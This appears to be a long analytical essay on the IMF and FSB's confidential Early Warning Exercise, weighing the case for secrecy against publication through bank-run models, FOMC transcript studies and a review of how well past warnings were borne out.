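Officials have discussed the exercise in general terms from the start. GlobalCapital reported at the 2009 Istanbul meetings that senior officials had received the results behind closed doors. Lipsky nevertheless told a press conference that the exercise could be called a "stress test of the global system." Youssef Boutros-Ghali, then the IMFC's chair, said it helped establish the probabilities of events that "look innocuous to most countries" but do enormous damage to the world economy. Neither is quoted naming a specific event.

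Jonathan Ostry, who was leading the exercise for the IMF, said in Istanbul that its results should become apparent in the IMF's published reports. He seems to have been right. Senior IMF staff later told the Independent Evaluation Office that they often used the exercise to choose topics for the Global Financial Stability Report and looked for ways to put its main messages into blogs and speeches. Robinson also heard of a finance minister who had used an idea from the exercise in a speech. Some of the content therefore reaches the public, but it isn't identified as coming from the exercise, so someone reading an IMF blog post about a new risk can't tell whether ministers heard a blunter version six months earlier.

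The evaluations are the best source on the topics presented. The IEO disclosed that the April 2013 presentation dealt with the risks of unwinding the unusually loose monetary policy that followed the crisis. The "taper tantrum" came a month later, when markets became turbulent after the US central bank indicated that it might buy fewer bonds. The IEO also disclosed that ministers had heard about a possible slowdown in China (October 2013), a crisis starting among wealth managers (October 2014), and a rise in American protectionism (April 2015). In October 2018 the IMF returned to a topic centred on finance and the wider economy, after two years on other subjects.

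These disclosures are useful, but most are only a sentence or two long, and the one about April 2013 came more than five years after the session. They give the subject of a warning but not its wording, the countries named or the advice given, which a reader would need to judge how candid the warning was.

Ministers' reports to their own parliaments and governments would be a natural place to look for more. In *Verslag voorjaarsvergadering IMF op 15 en 16 april in Washington DC*, Dijsselbloem (2016), then the Dutch finance minister, gave parliament a fairly detailed account of that spring's IMFC meeting, where the Netherlands had represented its constituency. He reported that the Netherlands found the IMF's view of advanced economies too gloomy and that members had discussed a possible Brexit, but he didn't mention the Early Warning Exercise.

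Austria's finance minister, Magnus Brunner, spoke for his country's constituency at the April 2024 meeting. His report to the cabinet, BMF's *Frühjahrstagung des IWF und der Weltbankgruppe* (2024), mentions the fifth anniversary of a coalition of finance ministers on climate change but not the exercise. A member of parliament who relied on these two ministers' reports wouldn't learn that the exercise exists. Two reports are a small sample, and neither minister says whether he attended the closed session, but each led his delegation on behalf of a group of countries and so would probably have been entitled to a seat.

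Outsiders can guess the FSB's half more easily than the IMF's, because it stays close to what the FSB already discusses in public. After a June meeting in London, the FSB said its members were particularly concerned that a combination of shocks could set off several vulnerabilities at once (FSB, 2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 ministers and governors that markets could still suffer a disorderly correction. The summary of his letter in the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessments* calls the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system.

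Officials sometimes disclose what happens at these meetings. In October 2026 a senior US Treasury official told Reuters that Washington wanted the IMFC chair's statement to call AI "super intelligence" (*IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*, 2026). The published text uses "advanced intelligence technologies" instead. That same week, Germany's central bank president, Joachim Nagel, said at a bank event that he was proud so many delegates had joined the walkout over Russia, The Business Times reported.

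Neither the IMF nor the FSB appears to have disclosed a topic from the Early Warning Exercise in 2025 or 2026, or announced a new format. No leaked account of a session from those years seems to have reached the press, although a brief mention in a specialist publication would be easy to miss. The 2014 rules may have changed without outsiders noticing.

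## Deciding whether a warning should stay secret

The IMF and the FSB could have three reasons to keep a warning secret. Publishing it might start the run it describes, the people giving it might soften it for a public audience, or officials who know their own country's weaknesses might refuse to discuss them. Only the danger of a run depends on the warning's subject, so it can justify secrecy for some topics but not others. The other two reasons depend on who is speaking and who is listening, so they would apply even to a warning about slow growth, which is unlikely to cause panic.

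### How a warning can start a run

Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* how a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. In an invented example, 100 savers deposit $1 each and the bank lends all the money out. The loans will be worth $150 in a year but only $100 if the bank sells them today. Anyone may withdraw $1.10 early, and those who wait share whatever is left.

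If 20 savers need cash early, the bank pays out $22. The remaining $78 of loans grows to $117, so each of the 80 who waited gets $1.46. But if everyone asks for $1.10 at once, the bank runs out of money after paying 90 savers, and the last ten get almost nothing. A saver who expects 73 or more of the others to withdraw does better by joining them, even if she thinks the loans are good.

Calm and panic are therefore both self-confirming, and the model doesn't determine which one will happen. Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything people all observe could tip them from one to the other, and they gave a negative government forecast as an example. Even a wrong forecast could do this, because a saver who thinks the IMF has made a mistake still has to consider what other savers will do when they read it.

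The same thing can happen in markets without depositors. If the IMF published a warning that dozens of pension funds held the same derivatives and were short of cash, a bond dealer who read it would want to sell government bonds before the funds had to. The dealer's sales would push interest rates up, and that could set off the margin calls. (The funds can read too, and some of them would raise cash in time, which is the point of warning them.)

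Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, explained why people react so strongly to a public statement. In their model each person wants to be close to the truth and also close to what everyone else does. Each has a private estimate of the truth, and they all see the same public one. Write *r* for how much people care about matching others, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *α* and *β* for the precision of the public and private estimates. The weight that people give the public estimate is

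*α* ÷ (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*)

When the two estimates are equally precise and nobody cares about matching others, the weight on the public estimate is one half, as a statistician would choose. It rises to two-thirds when *r* is 0.5 and to 83 percent when *r* is 0.8. Because people rely on the public estimate more than its accuracy justifies, a mistake in it pushes everyone in the same wrong direction.

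Many readers took this as an argument against transparency. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model favors openness except in unusual circumstances, and he is right about the algebra. Making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if *α* is smaller than (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1)*β*. The product of the two brackets is at most one-eighth, so private information has to be more than eight times as precise as public information. That is hard to believe for the FSB's half of the exercise, which relies on supervisors' data that investors don't have. It is a bit more plausible for an idea that the IMF's team picked up from hedge fund managers. However, the model has no banks that can fail, so it doesn't rule out the kind of run that Diamond and Dybvig described.

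Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, considered a closely related decision. In a stress test, supervisors estimate how each bank would cope with a severe downturn. The authors identified four costs of publishing the results:

- Banks that lend to each other in a squeeze may stop once they know which of them are weak.
- Managers may choose assets that do well in the test over assets that are better for the bank.
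- Investors may overreact to the published results, much as in Morris and Shin's model.
- Traders may do less research of their own, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra still favored disclosure because they thought it made the financial system more stable. Most of these drawbacks also depend on naming individual banks, which a presentation about the world economy can usually avoid. A warning that names a country is more likely to cause similar problems, since investors can pull their money out of a country almost as easily as out of a bank.

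### How small the danger has to be

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the decision depends on. A crisis would cost 100, and its probability is 5 percent, or 3 percent if officials act. A private warning makes them act half the time, so the probability averages 4 percent and the expected cost is 4. A public warning makes them act 90 percent of the time because voters and investors are watching, which lowers the expected cost to 3.2.

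Publication may also start the crisis by itself. If *q* is the chance of that, the expected cost of a public warning is

100*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) = 3.2 + 96.8*q*

This equals the private warning's cost of 4 when *q* is 0.8 ÷ 96.8, or about 0.8 percent. Publication is the better choice only if it has less than about one chance in 120 of starting a crisis. The threshold is low because publication improves the odds only slightly, while a panic would bring on the full cost at once.

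| Illustration with invented figures | Cost of private warning | Cost of public warning if it starts no panic | Publish if the chance of starting a crisis is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| Officials act on 80% of private warnings | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| Officials act on 10% of private warnings | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| Authors soften the public version, so officials act on 60% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
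| Action cuts the chance of a crisis to 1% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| A crisis is four times as likely (20%, or 12% with action) | 16.0 | 12.8 | 3.7% |
| A panic started by publication costs only 50 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.7% |

The total cost of a crisis does not affect the threshold as long as it is the same in every case, because doubling it to 200 doubles both sides of the comparison. The severity of a crisis is therefore not enough to justify secrecy, since it is also a reason to give the warning most likely to prevent the crisis.

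How much risk of panic is worth taking to publish a warning depends heavily on whether private warnings work. If ministers act on most private warnings, publication adds little and isn't worth much risk, but it can be worth a larger risk if they ignore most of them. The secrecy meant to make private warnings effective also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they are. If the public version is softened so much that officials act on it less than half the time, the private warning is better even when there is no danger of a panic.

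The calculation slightly understates the case for publication in two ways. First, it assumes that a private warning stays private, although some 80 people hear it. If one in ten private warnings leaked, and a leaked warning were as likely to cause a panic as a published one, the threshold would rise to about 0.9 percent. A leak might well be more frightening than publication, because readers would also learn that their governments had been hiding something. Second, the calculation leaves out everyone except officials. Zettelmeyer points out that published analysis can help prevent crises by enabling investors to price risks correctly. In that case, a public warning would reduce the danger even if no minister acted.

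The IMF could not apply this threshold directly because nobody can tell a 0.5 percent chance of panic from a 1 percent chance. It is much easier to ask who could withdraw their money, and how quickly. The team's topics included long-term stagnation in rich countries in 2012 and American protectionism in 2015, and hardly anyone would withdraw their savings because of a warning about either. A warning about a crisis starting among wealth managers, the team's topic in October 2014, is more sensitive because clients can ask for their money back.

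Two episodes suggest that it also matters whether officials have a remedy ready. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings the next day, and the run eased only after the government guaranteed deposits. In May 2009 American regulators published stress test results for 19 large banks and announced that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. No run followed. The government had already made a credible promise to supply capital that the banks couldn't raise elsewhere. Two cases can't prove much, but ministers who hear privately about a weakness that might cause a run could use the time before it becomes public to prepare a remedy.

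### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

The best evidence on whether publicity makes people less candid comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the committee's meetings became a natural experiment in transparency. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, discovered and disclosed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish later ones after five years. This let economists compare how the same people talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

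Greenspan had told Congress that members of the Federal Open Market Committee tried out half-formed ideas on each other, and warned that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if they had to worry about publicity.

FOMC members had many private disagreements that publicity could suppress. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the transcripts to show that members voiced disagreement about short-term interest rates roughly 30 percent of the time but voted against the decision only 7.5 percent of the time. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented from 9 percent of official decisions but 40 percent of votes in their private conferences. Publicity doesn't always keep open dissent so low, however. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee votes, and members dissented 17 percent of the time in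 the years after mid-1998.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the 1993 change as a test. They modeled committee members who care what outsiders think of their abilities, and compared their reasons for speaking up in private and in public. They then recorded who had disagreed in the meetings. Members became less willing to voice dissent after 1993. An earlier version of the paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports this for dissent over both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias," its signal about where rates might go next.

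A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things changed at about the same time. The Clinton administration appointed more academic economists to the Fed's board, staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, and the economy went through different phases. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Newcomers have more need to build a reputation, so publicity should affect them more, while a recession or a new editing policy should affect everybody. The sample covered four years on each side of the change and the 19 people who were on the committee when it happened.

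Software sorted the members' words into 40 topics, and the researchers analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members discuss the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. In the second, they debate what to do about interest rates.

In the policy debate after 1993, members on average spoke about 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They also used 45 percent more numbers. This sounds a lot like people reading prepared speeches, which is roughly what Greenspan had predicted.

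Newcomers changed more than veterans. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer cut questions by an additional 52 percent of the earlier average and statements by an additional 34 percent. Newcomers also covered fewer subjects in the debate, and their likelihood of agreeing with Greenspan rose by about 3 percentage points relative to the veteran's. That effect is modest, but members already agreed with him more than four times out of five, which left little room for an increase. Agreement across the whole committee barely changed.

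When Hansen and colleagues applied the stricter comparison to Meade and Stasavage's data on dissent, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This somewhat weakens the case for a large loss of candor. The drop in questions and back-and-forth is much better established than the drop in outright disagreement.

Publicity also seems to have made members prepare more. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers by 48 percent relative to veterans and raised a wider range of topics. To weigh this against the increased conformity, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured each member's influence by how much colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the gain in preparation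 probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

That conclusion may be right for the Fed, but the score measures which topics catch on, so it misses any objection that someone decided not to raise. In a meeting about unlikely disasters, that objection could easily be the most valuable one. The transcripts also can't show whether members moved their real arguments to phone calls and corridor conversations before the meeting. Finance ministers may already have done something similar if they do hold their frankest conversation over breakfast, as Brooks and colleagues heard.

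Losing dissent may also do relatively little damage to the Fed's decisions. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025), the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. The Early Warning Exercise ends without any decision, so the discussion is most of what it produces, and a duller discussion would harm it more than it would harm the Fed.

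The transcripts are better evidence about publishing what ministers say than about publishing what the IMF tells them. Committee members at the Fed had to worry about their own words being published under their names. If the IMF published only its slides, ministers could still speak as frankly as before in the discussion that followed. The Fed results are a good reason not to publish a record of that discussion, even after a delay, but a weaker reason to keep the slides secret. The gain in preparation is a reason to publish them, because a team that expects outside economists to check its work will probably check it more carefully itself.

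### Officials who would rather not say

If officials refuse to discuss a weakness, there may be no warning at all, not even a softened one. IMF staff told Robinson that some governments were unwilling to talk about particularly sensitive risks in the yearly reviews of their economies.

Under the FSB's auspices, national authorities collect detailed balance sheets from the largest international banks, but legal and confidentiality rules severely restrict the IMF's access to them. The IMF therefore has to analyze the financial system for its half of the exercise with limited access to some of the best data behind the FSB's half. Publishing more could make this worse, because a supervisor who expects to see confidential figures in a public report has a reason to stop sharing them, and outsiders wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

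Secrecy from the public solves this problem only if the public is the audience officials fear. A finance minister may be more worried about the other ministers in the room, whose banks lend to his country and whose regulators could tell those banks to stop. Robinson heard that some participants were defensive even in the closed session, so confidentiality seems to encourage less candor than the organizers hoped. Participants would probably be even more defensive in front of journalists. But an institution that wants a government to admit a weakness might have more success in a one-to-one conversation than in a secret meeting of 80 people.

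An outsider can sometimes publish what the responsible authority would rather not say. Zettelmeyer compared the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report with the stability reports of national and regional authorities, such as the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, and found the national and regional reports somewhat more guarded. He attributes this mostly to who writes them. A central bank that writes about financial stability is usually also partly or wholly responsible for it, and tends to explain its policies instead of criticizing them. Publicity can't explain the difference, because all of these reports are public.

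No single rule easily explains what the IMF chooses to publish. The Fiscal Monitor rates the fiscal vulnerability of named countries. The IMF keeps the Vulnerability Exercise's country ratings internal, but it publishes a yearly paper on the results for low-income countries, by region and group, because it considers those results less market-sensitive. The quarterly list of global risks is also confidential, although a patient reader could reconstruct it from the risk tables in published country reports.

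Robinson thought the IMF might as well publish the list, but he wanted to keep the Vulnerability Exercise internal so that it would remain entirely technical. This is a sensible reason for secrecy that has little to do with panic, because a government has much more reason to lobby the people who produce a rating once it is public.

### Does secrecy explain the candor?

Warnings may not need to be confidential to be candid. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the published Global Financial Stability Report was more candid than most IMF publications on difficult and contentious issues, and that it generally took enough care not to unsettle markets. The office gave two reasons for this candor. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the Executive Board or governments, and the staff who write it don't have to maintain a relationship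 with the authorities they criticize.

The complaints from governments are fairly good evidence that the report made pointed criticisms. French and German officials objected to its comments on their banks' profits, and Chinese officials objected to its analysis of shadow banking and corporate debt. Some officials wanted to see sensitive passages before the report circulated so that they could correct mistakes. Others thought this would weaken the report and damage its credibility.

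Officials also complained that they couldn't reproduce the results because the IMF hadn't shared the data, and that the data sometimes didn't match their own. A confidential presentation probably contains similar mistakes, but far fewer people could find them. Ministers who hear a surprising number for the first time, with no papers in front of them, can do little to check it.

The Office found the public report's messages on financial regulation often mild and sometimes inconsistent, especially on standards that governments had recently agreed. In April 2014 the report called for the largest banks to hold more capital, but in October 2016 it assessed whether they met the minimum requirements and not whether the minimum was high enough. Raising that question seems very unlikely to have started a run, so perhaps the IMF was reluctant to reopen a deal that its members had only just made. A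 private channel might help with this kind of political caution, but the FSB's private presentation is unlikely to do so because the people who negotiated the standards help to write the presentation.

Robinson doubted that the exercise needed so much secrecy. He accepted that publishing some of its analysis could unsettle markets, but people outside the IMF were already discussing many of the same issues, and much of the material didn't seem especially confidential to him. He thought the IMF could publish the main points, perhaps in a speech by its management, without much danger to markets or to the discussion among ministers. He had reviewed recent presentations, so his judgment should count for more than that of people who haven't seen any.

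Zettelmeyer, who had also studied the material, called confidentiality essential for attracting the most senior policymakers and getting them to talk to each other. This is partly because of exclusivity. A minister may come in person because the meeting is small and hard to get into, but might send a deputy if the slides would be online the next morning. The worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it, and ministers attend many meetings where the speeches are public. The Independent Evaluation Office also believed that limited attendance allowed more sensitive topics and more vigorous discussion, though it had no open version of the exercise for comparison.

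The IMF team's candor could also come from its freedom from review, which Zettelmeyer partly credits, and this explanation fits the evidence better than secrecy does. The SCAV's chair presents the FSB's half just as confidentially, but the committee's members can object to the slides beforehand, and the presentation produces less discussion. The Global Financial Stability Report is public but fairly blunt, and its authors don't depend on the goodwill of the governments they write about. In both cases, it seems to matter more whether the people being criticized have power over the authors than whether the public can read the result.

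The comparison is imperfect because the FSB also chooses drier topics and much of its audience has already seen the material, so its presentation might fail to interest them even if nobody could veto a slide. The April 2013 warning about the end of easy money in the United States was blunt, but the team that gave it was working both in secret and without the usual review, so either could explain its bluntness.

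Much of the caution at the IMF also begins well before anything reaches the public. In a 2013 staff survey that Robinson cites, fewer than 20 percent of junior and mid-level professional staff agreed that the IMF had a climate in which employees could challenge traditional ways of doing things, compared with 58 percent of the most senior staff. Senior staff suggested to him that supervisors censored their own teams' work to avoid trouble in the review process. An economist in that position worries more about her manager than about the press, so keeping the final slides confidential won't make her more candid, but letting her team bypass the review might.

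The most persuasive argument for secrecy may be that it makes this freedom possible. Outsiders treat what the IMF publishes as the institution's opinion, so departments want to make sure they can accept it. Under an internal agreement called the Flagship Compact, when one of the main published reports covers a subject that another report leads on, it has to follow that report's position and, on policy advice, its wording as well. The early warning team can skip much of this partly because so few people see its work. If management published the slides, department heads would probably ask to review them first, and the presentation might become as cautious as everything else the IMF publishes.

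If so, secrecy and freedom from review aren't really competing explanations, since secrecy helps the IMF tolerate the lack of review. But the IMF could also protect an independent team without secrecy. The Global Financial Stability Report's disclaimer already lets staff publish views that the Executive Board may not share. Management could extend that disclaimer to the early warning team and order other departments not to interfere with its draft.

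The IMF could try this at fairly little risk in a session on a subject that can't cause a run, such as protectionism or declining trust. It could tell the team at the outset that the slides would be public and that no other department could change them. The ministers' discussion would stay closed. The IEO could then compare those slides with the confidential ones from earlier sessions and judge whether the team had held back.

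## Checking whether the warnings were right

The IEO has compared the confidential sessions with the IMF's published reports once. Zettelmeyer, then at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, read the storyboards of every session from 2013 to 2017 and interviewed the people who had led the IMF's teams. He also spoke to several policymakers who had attended a session or worked for someone who had. He then checked when the same topics had appeared in the World Economic Outlook and the Global Financial Stability Report.

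The team wrote the storyboards for use in the sessions, so nobody could later change the date of a warning to make it look better. The interviews are weaker evidence because team leaders probably remember the warnings that came true better than those that didn't, and they have some interest in the exercise looking good.

Comparing dates shows whether the team raised a topic before the rest of the IMF did, but not whether the warning was right or new to people outside the IMF. A six-month lead over the World Economic Outlook could mean that the team was quick or that the Outlook was slow. To tell which, Zettelmeyer would have had to compare the sessions with what banks, academics and newspapers were writing at the time, and he doesn't report doing so. Robinson found that outsiders were already discussing many of the same issues, which suggests that the team's lead would be smaller in that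 comparison.

Zettelmeyer's most favorable verdict, an "almost unqualified 'Yes'", was on whether the topics and depth of analysis suited the exercise's objectives. A team could meet that standard even if its warnings never came true.

### The known warnings

| Session | Subject | When the IMF published on it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Long-term stagnation in advanced economies | Well afterward | Hard to say, because stagnation has no clear start |
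| April 2013 | A mismanaged exit from easy US monetary policy | Partly at the same time, more fully from October 2013 | Market turmoil from May 2013 |
| October 2013 | A slowdown in China | Partly at the same time, more fully six months later | Slower growth, and market turbulence in 2015 |
| October 2014 | A crisis starting among wealth managers | From April 2014, but in similar depth only in 2015 | No such crisis by 2018 |
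| April 2015 | US protectionism, provoked by a growing trade deficit | Among the stability report's risks from October 2016 | A trade conflict by 2018 |
| October 2016 to April 2018 | Politics, technology, fragmentation and declining trust | Less overlap than before | Too general to check |

Zettelmeyer writes that the team warned of stagnation well before the economist Larry Summers "coined" the term "secular stagnation." Summers in fact revived the term, which economists had used in the 1930s. The warning about wealth managers was the IMF's first thorough one, though the IMF had warned about them before.

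The team's lead on China was shorter than the six months Zettelmeyer gives. Robinson compared the IMF's documents from September and October 2013 and found warnings about China in several of them. The confidential list of global risks gave a sharp slowdown there a medium likelihood, the World Economic Outlook included one in its downside scenario, and the stability report called rapid credit growth among China's shadow banks a key vulnerability. The team was probably still more thorough than its colleagues.

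The slowdown did come. Dijsselbloem (2015) told the Dutch parliament in *Verslag jaarvergadering IMF op 9 en 10 oktober in Lima* that the IMF expected world growth to fall from 3.4 to 3.1 percent that year, mainly because of weaker growth in emerging economies, including China.

The warning about protectionism has held up best. *Verslag van de vergadering van het International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC)* (Hoekstra, 2018) reports that Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, thought an escalating trade conflict could reduce world GDP by 0.8 percent. Ministers in the closed session had heard about the danger three and a half years earlier.

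Zettelmeyer chose these examples to show how often the team was early. He gives a specific subject for four of the eleven sessions from April 2013 to April 2018, a general description covering another four, and no topic for the other three (April 2014, October 2015 and April 2016). His 2012 example predates the period he was evaluating. If the exercise has run twice a year without a break since its dry run in 2009, the October 2026 session was the 36th, and outsiders know the specific subject of five.

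### How the published report did

Zettelmeyer put the Global Financial Stability Report through a harder test. He listed six events between 2013 and 2016 that shook markets and might have become crises, and asked whether the report had warned of each one at some point in the preceding two or three years:

- The turmoil in emerging markets after May 2013.
- The fall in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015.
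- Greece's near-exit from the euro in July 2015.
- The turbulence in Chinese shares and the Chinese currency in 2015.
- The drop in share prices in advanced economies in early 2016.
- Britain's vote in June 2016 to leave the European Union.

Of the events checked, only the drop in share prices had been adequately warned about. The report had repeatedly described prices as "stretched" and warned that a small loss of confidence could cause a large correction. It mentioned a possible British exit just before the referendum, but analyzed the potential effects on financial stability only afterward.

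Zettelmeyer is fairly forgiving of most of these misses, because most of the events did little lasting damage, but he calls the neglect of commodity prices "inexcusable." Emerging economies have suffered hundreds of crises since the 1820s, typically after global credit tightened or commodity prices fell, and the report had concentrated on credit. Robinson's comparison shows that IMF staff had included a sustained decline in commodity prices on the confidential risk list of September 2013, about a year before oil prices collapsed, though they gave it a low likelihood. The World Economic Outlook had also discussed the possibility in a special section but left it off its list of main risks.

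The stability report also tended to warn about things that had just happened, which makes it look slow. Zettelmeyer offers a good defense of this habit. Suppose that staff issue a warning whenever they think an event has at least a 2 percent chance. They put one event at 1 percent and don't warn about it. That is a mistake, because the true chance is 20 percent, and the event happens. If the chance of a repeat is 5 percent, they should now warn about it, even though a repeat is less likely than the first event was.

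Zettelmeyer had the storyboards, but he doesn't report testing the confidential sessions against the same six events. Among the known topics, the April 2013 warning matches the first event. The October 2013 warning is related to the turbulence in Chinese markets, although slower growth is a different problem from a falling stock market. None of the known topics matches Greece, commodities, the British vote or the share prices of early 2016.

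That makes one or two out of six, hardly better than the published report. The real score could be higher, because any of the three undisclosed sessions might have covered one of the remaining events. But the closed exercise seems better than the published report at anticipating events partly because Zettelmeyer counted the report's misses and gave examples of the exercise's successes.

### The warning of April 2013

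The IMF had worried about money pouring into emerging markets since 2009, but its economists didn't think low interest rates in rich countries were the main reason. The spring 2011 Global Financial Stability Report found little evidence that central banks' bond-buying had caused the surge. The World Economic Outlook that spring added that easy money would not harm emerging economies as long as it stabilized output in the rich ones. Robinson points out that this implies a well-managed end to easy money should be good for emerging markets too, a conclusion nobody at the IMF had drawn.

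In early 2013 the US economy was improving, and the Early Warning Group began to ask what would happen when the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy. The question set off what Robinson calls an intense debate inside the IMF. One side, relying on standard economic models, argued that the Fed would tighten because Americans were spending more, and that other countries would gain by selling more to them. The other side feared a disorderly reaction in financial markets, with interest rates jumping well above the level the recovery justified. The Tail Risk Group had flagged this danger in February, but only as one of 19 risks.

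The two sides did not settle the argument before the April meetings, so the IMF's documents that month gave different messages:

- In the World Economic Outlook, staff wrote that the Fed might have to raise rates earlier than planned, but that any extra rise in emerging markets' borrowing costs would probably be limited and temporary. They expected the overall effect to be positive.
- In the stability report, staff stressed the danger that money would keep flowing into emerging markets, and added that these economies could be vulnerable when global rates eventually rose. A box in a later chapter discussed the risks of an exit.
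- In the Global Policy Agenda, her summary for ministers, the managing director noted that many emerging economies were worried about a rapid reversal of the inflows.
- In a published note for the G20, staff warned that the inflows could leave emerging economies open to a "sudden stop," and listed this under medium-term risks.
- In the Early Warning Exercise, the team said that an American recovery was good for the world but that countries should prepare for volatility. It presented a scenario in which long-term US interest rates rose more sharply than expected, explained how this might interact with weaknesses in emerging economies, and recommended specific measures.

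The confidential warning was the clearest, but its subject was public. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the IMF had used the same World Economic Outlook to repeat its warnings about the medium-term dangers of ultra-low rates. A careful reader of the published documents could have worked out much of what ministers heard, but might reasonably have believed the reassuring forecast in the World Economic Outlook instead.

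On May 22 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, testified to Congress, and investors grew afraid that the Fed would buy fewer bonds. Interest rates in emerging markets rose significantly more than standard models had predicted. *Advanced‐country policies and emerging‐market currencies* cites a count in which the currencies of 36 of 53 emerging economies lost value. The rupee fell by 16 percent between April and August, although India's central bank raised interest rates and spent $13 billion of reserves to defend it.

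This was close to the team's scenario, and the part about existing weaknesses also holds up. *International Financial Spillovers to Emerging Market Economies* (Ahmed, Coulibaly and Zlate, 2015) found that financial markets deteriorated less in economies with better fundamentals, and that investors began to distinguish between strong and weak economies quite early in the episode. Countries whose ministers had followed the advice to reduce vulnerabilities in time would therefore probably have suffered less.

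The team did less well on timing. According to Zettelmeyer, it presented the exit as a medium-term risk rather than a short-term one, but the turmoil started about a month later. Robinson doesn't mention this qualification, and neither does the main report of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which cites the warning as a success that came one month before the event. Someone who reads only the main report could easily think that the team had expected the turmoil that spring.

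The early warning team was right about the exit itself, since the Fed did not decide to start reducing its purchases until December 18, months after markets had reacted to talk of an exit. Zettelmeyer blames a miscommunication by Bernanke that nobody could have predicted, and he largely excuses the stability report for that reason. The team deserves a bit more credit, because it had specifically warned that an exit could be mismanaged.

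### Who heard it

Only the people in the closed session heard the strongest version of the warning, and the version available to the public was the mildest. Ministers often told their officials little about these sessions, and Robinson found that many senior IMF staff didn't know what the team had presented. An IMF economist advising an emerging economy that spring could easily have passed on the World Economic Outlook's assessment without knowing that ministers had just heard a more worrying one.

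Robinson cites the episode as a case where more openness might have been useful and concludes that the exercise's poor communication probably weakened the warning's effect.

Circulating the warning more widely might not have achieved much by May. A government can't repair its finances or pay off its foreign debt in a month, and Robinson himself thinks April was rather late. A central bank could have bought some dollars, and companies with dollar debts could have insured themselves against a weaker currency. To do more, they would have needed the warning a year earlier, when the IMF was mainly worried about the euro area and slower growth in emerging economies.

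The rest of the IMF came to agree within months. Staff added the side effects of an exit to the confidential risk list in May and raised the rating in September. By then, a cross-departmental study, which management had ordered after the turmoil, had concluded that the exit could cause volatility with "significant spillovers." A public article, IMF (2015), quotes Karl Habermeier of the capital markets department making the same point in almost the same words.

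### Why tail warnings are hard to score

If the team gives 20 independent warnings and each has a 5 percent chance of coming true, the chance that none does is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36 percent. If each has a 2 percent chance, it is 67 percent. A team that judged every risk perfectly could therefore give two warnings a year for ten years without any of them coming true.

| Chance of each event | Chance that none of 20 happens | Warnings needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
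|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |

At two warnings a year, the team would need almost 30 years to issue 59 warnings and about 75 years to issue 149. Even then, a single hit would be little evidence of whether the team was good at choosing risks. A record with no hits is also weak evidence of incompetence, because it is only about twice as likely for a team whose risks have a 1 percent chance of happening as for one whose risks have a 5 percent chance.

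Real warnings are rarely independent, which makes the count even less informative. The stability report named a corporate debt crisis in China as a top concern in eight of the ten issues from 2013 to 2017. Those eight warnings are closer to one forecast than to eight separate ones. A European official complained to the evaluators that the report "cries wolf when there are no wolves and misses the bear." Zettelmeyer thought this unfair, because the report was only meant to identify what could go wrong. But he agreed that it would deserve some blame if it gave the same warning for years and something else went wrong.

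The known record of the Early Warning Exercise is suspiciously good. On a generous reading, three of the five specific warnings came true: the exit from easy money, China's slowdown and American protectionism. If each warning had a 5 percent chance of coming true, the chance of three or more doing so would be about 1 in 860. The team may have chosen fairly likely risks, since it preferred those near the tail to the most extreme ones. The evaluators may also have remembered the successes and overlooked the rest. Both explanations seem plausible, and only someone with the full set of storyboards could distinguish between them.

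Vague warnings are also easy to count as correct. China's growth was bound to slow at some point, so a warning of "a slowdown" is almost certain to come true unless it specifies the size and timing. A warning about declining trust is even harder to test, because it is hard to imagine what would prove it wrong. The IEO called the sessions on politics, technology and trust "quite prescient," but gave no examples readers could check. The April 2013 warning is easier to judge because the team described a particular shock and how it would spread.

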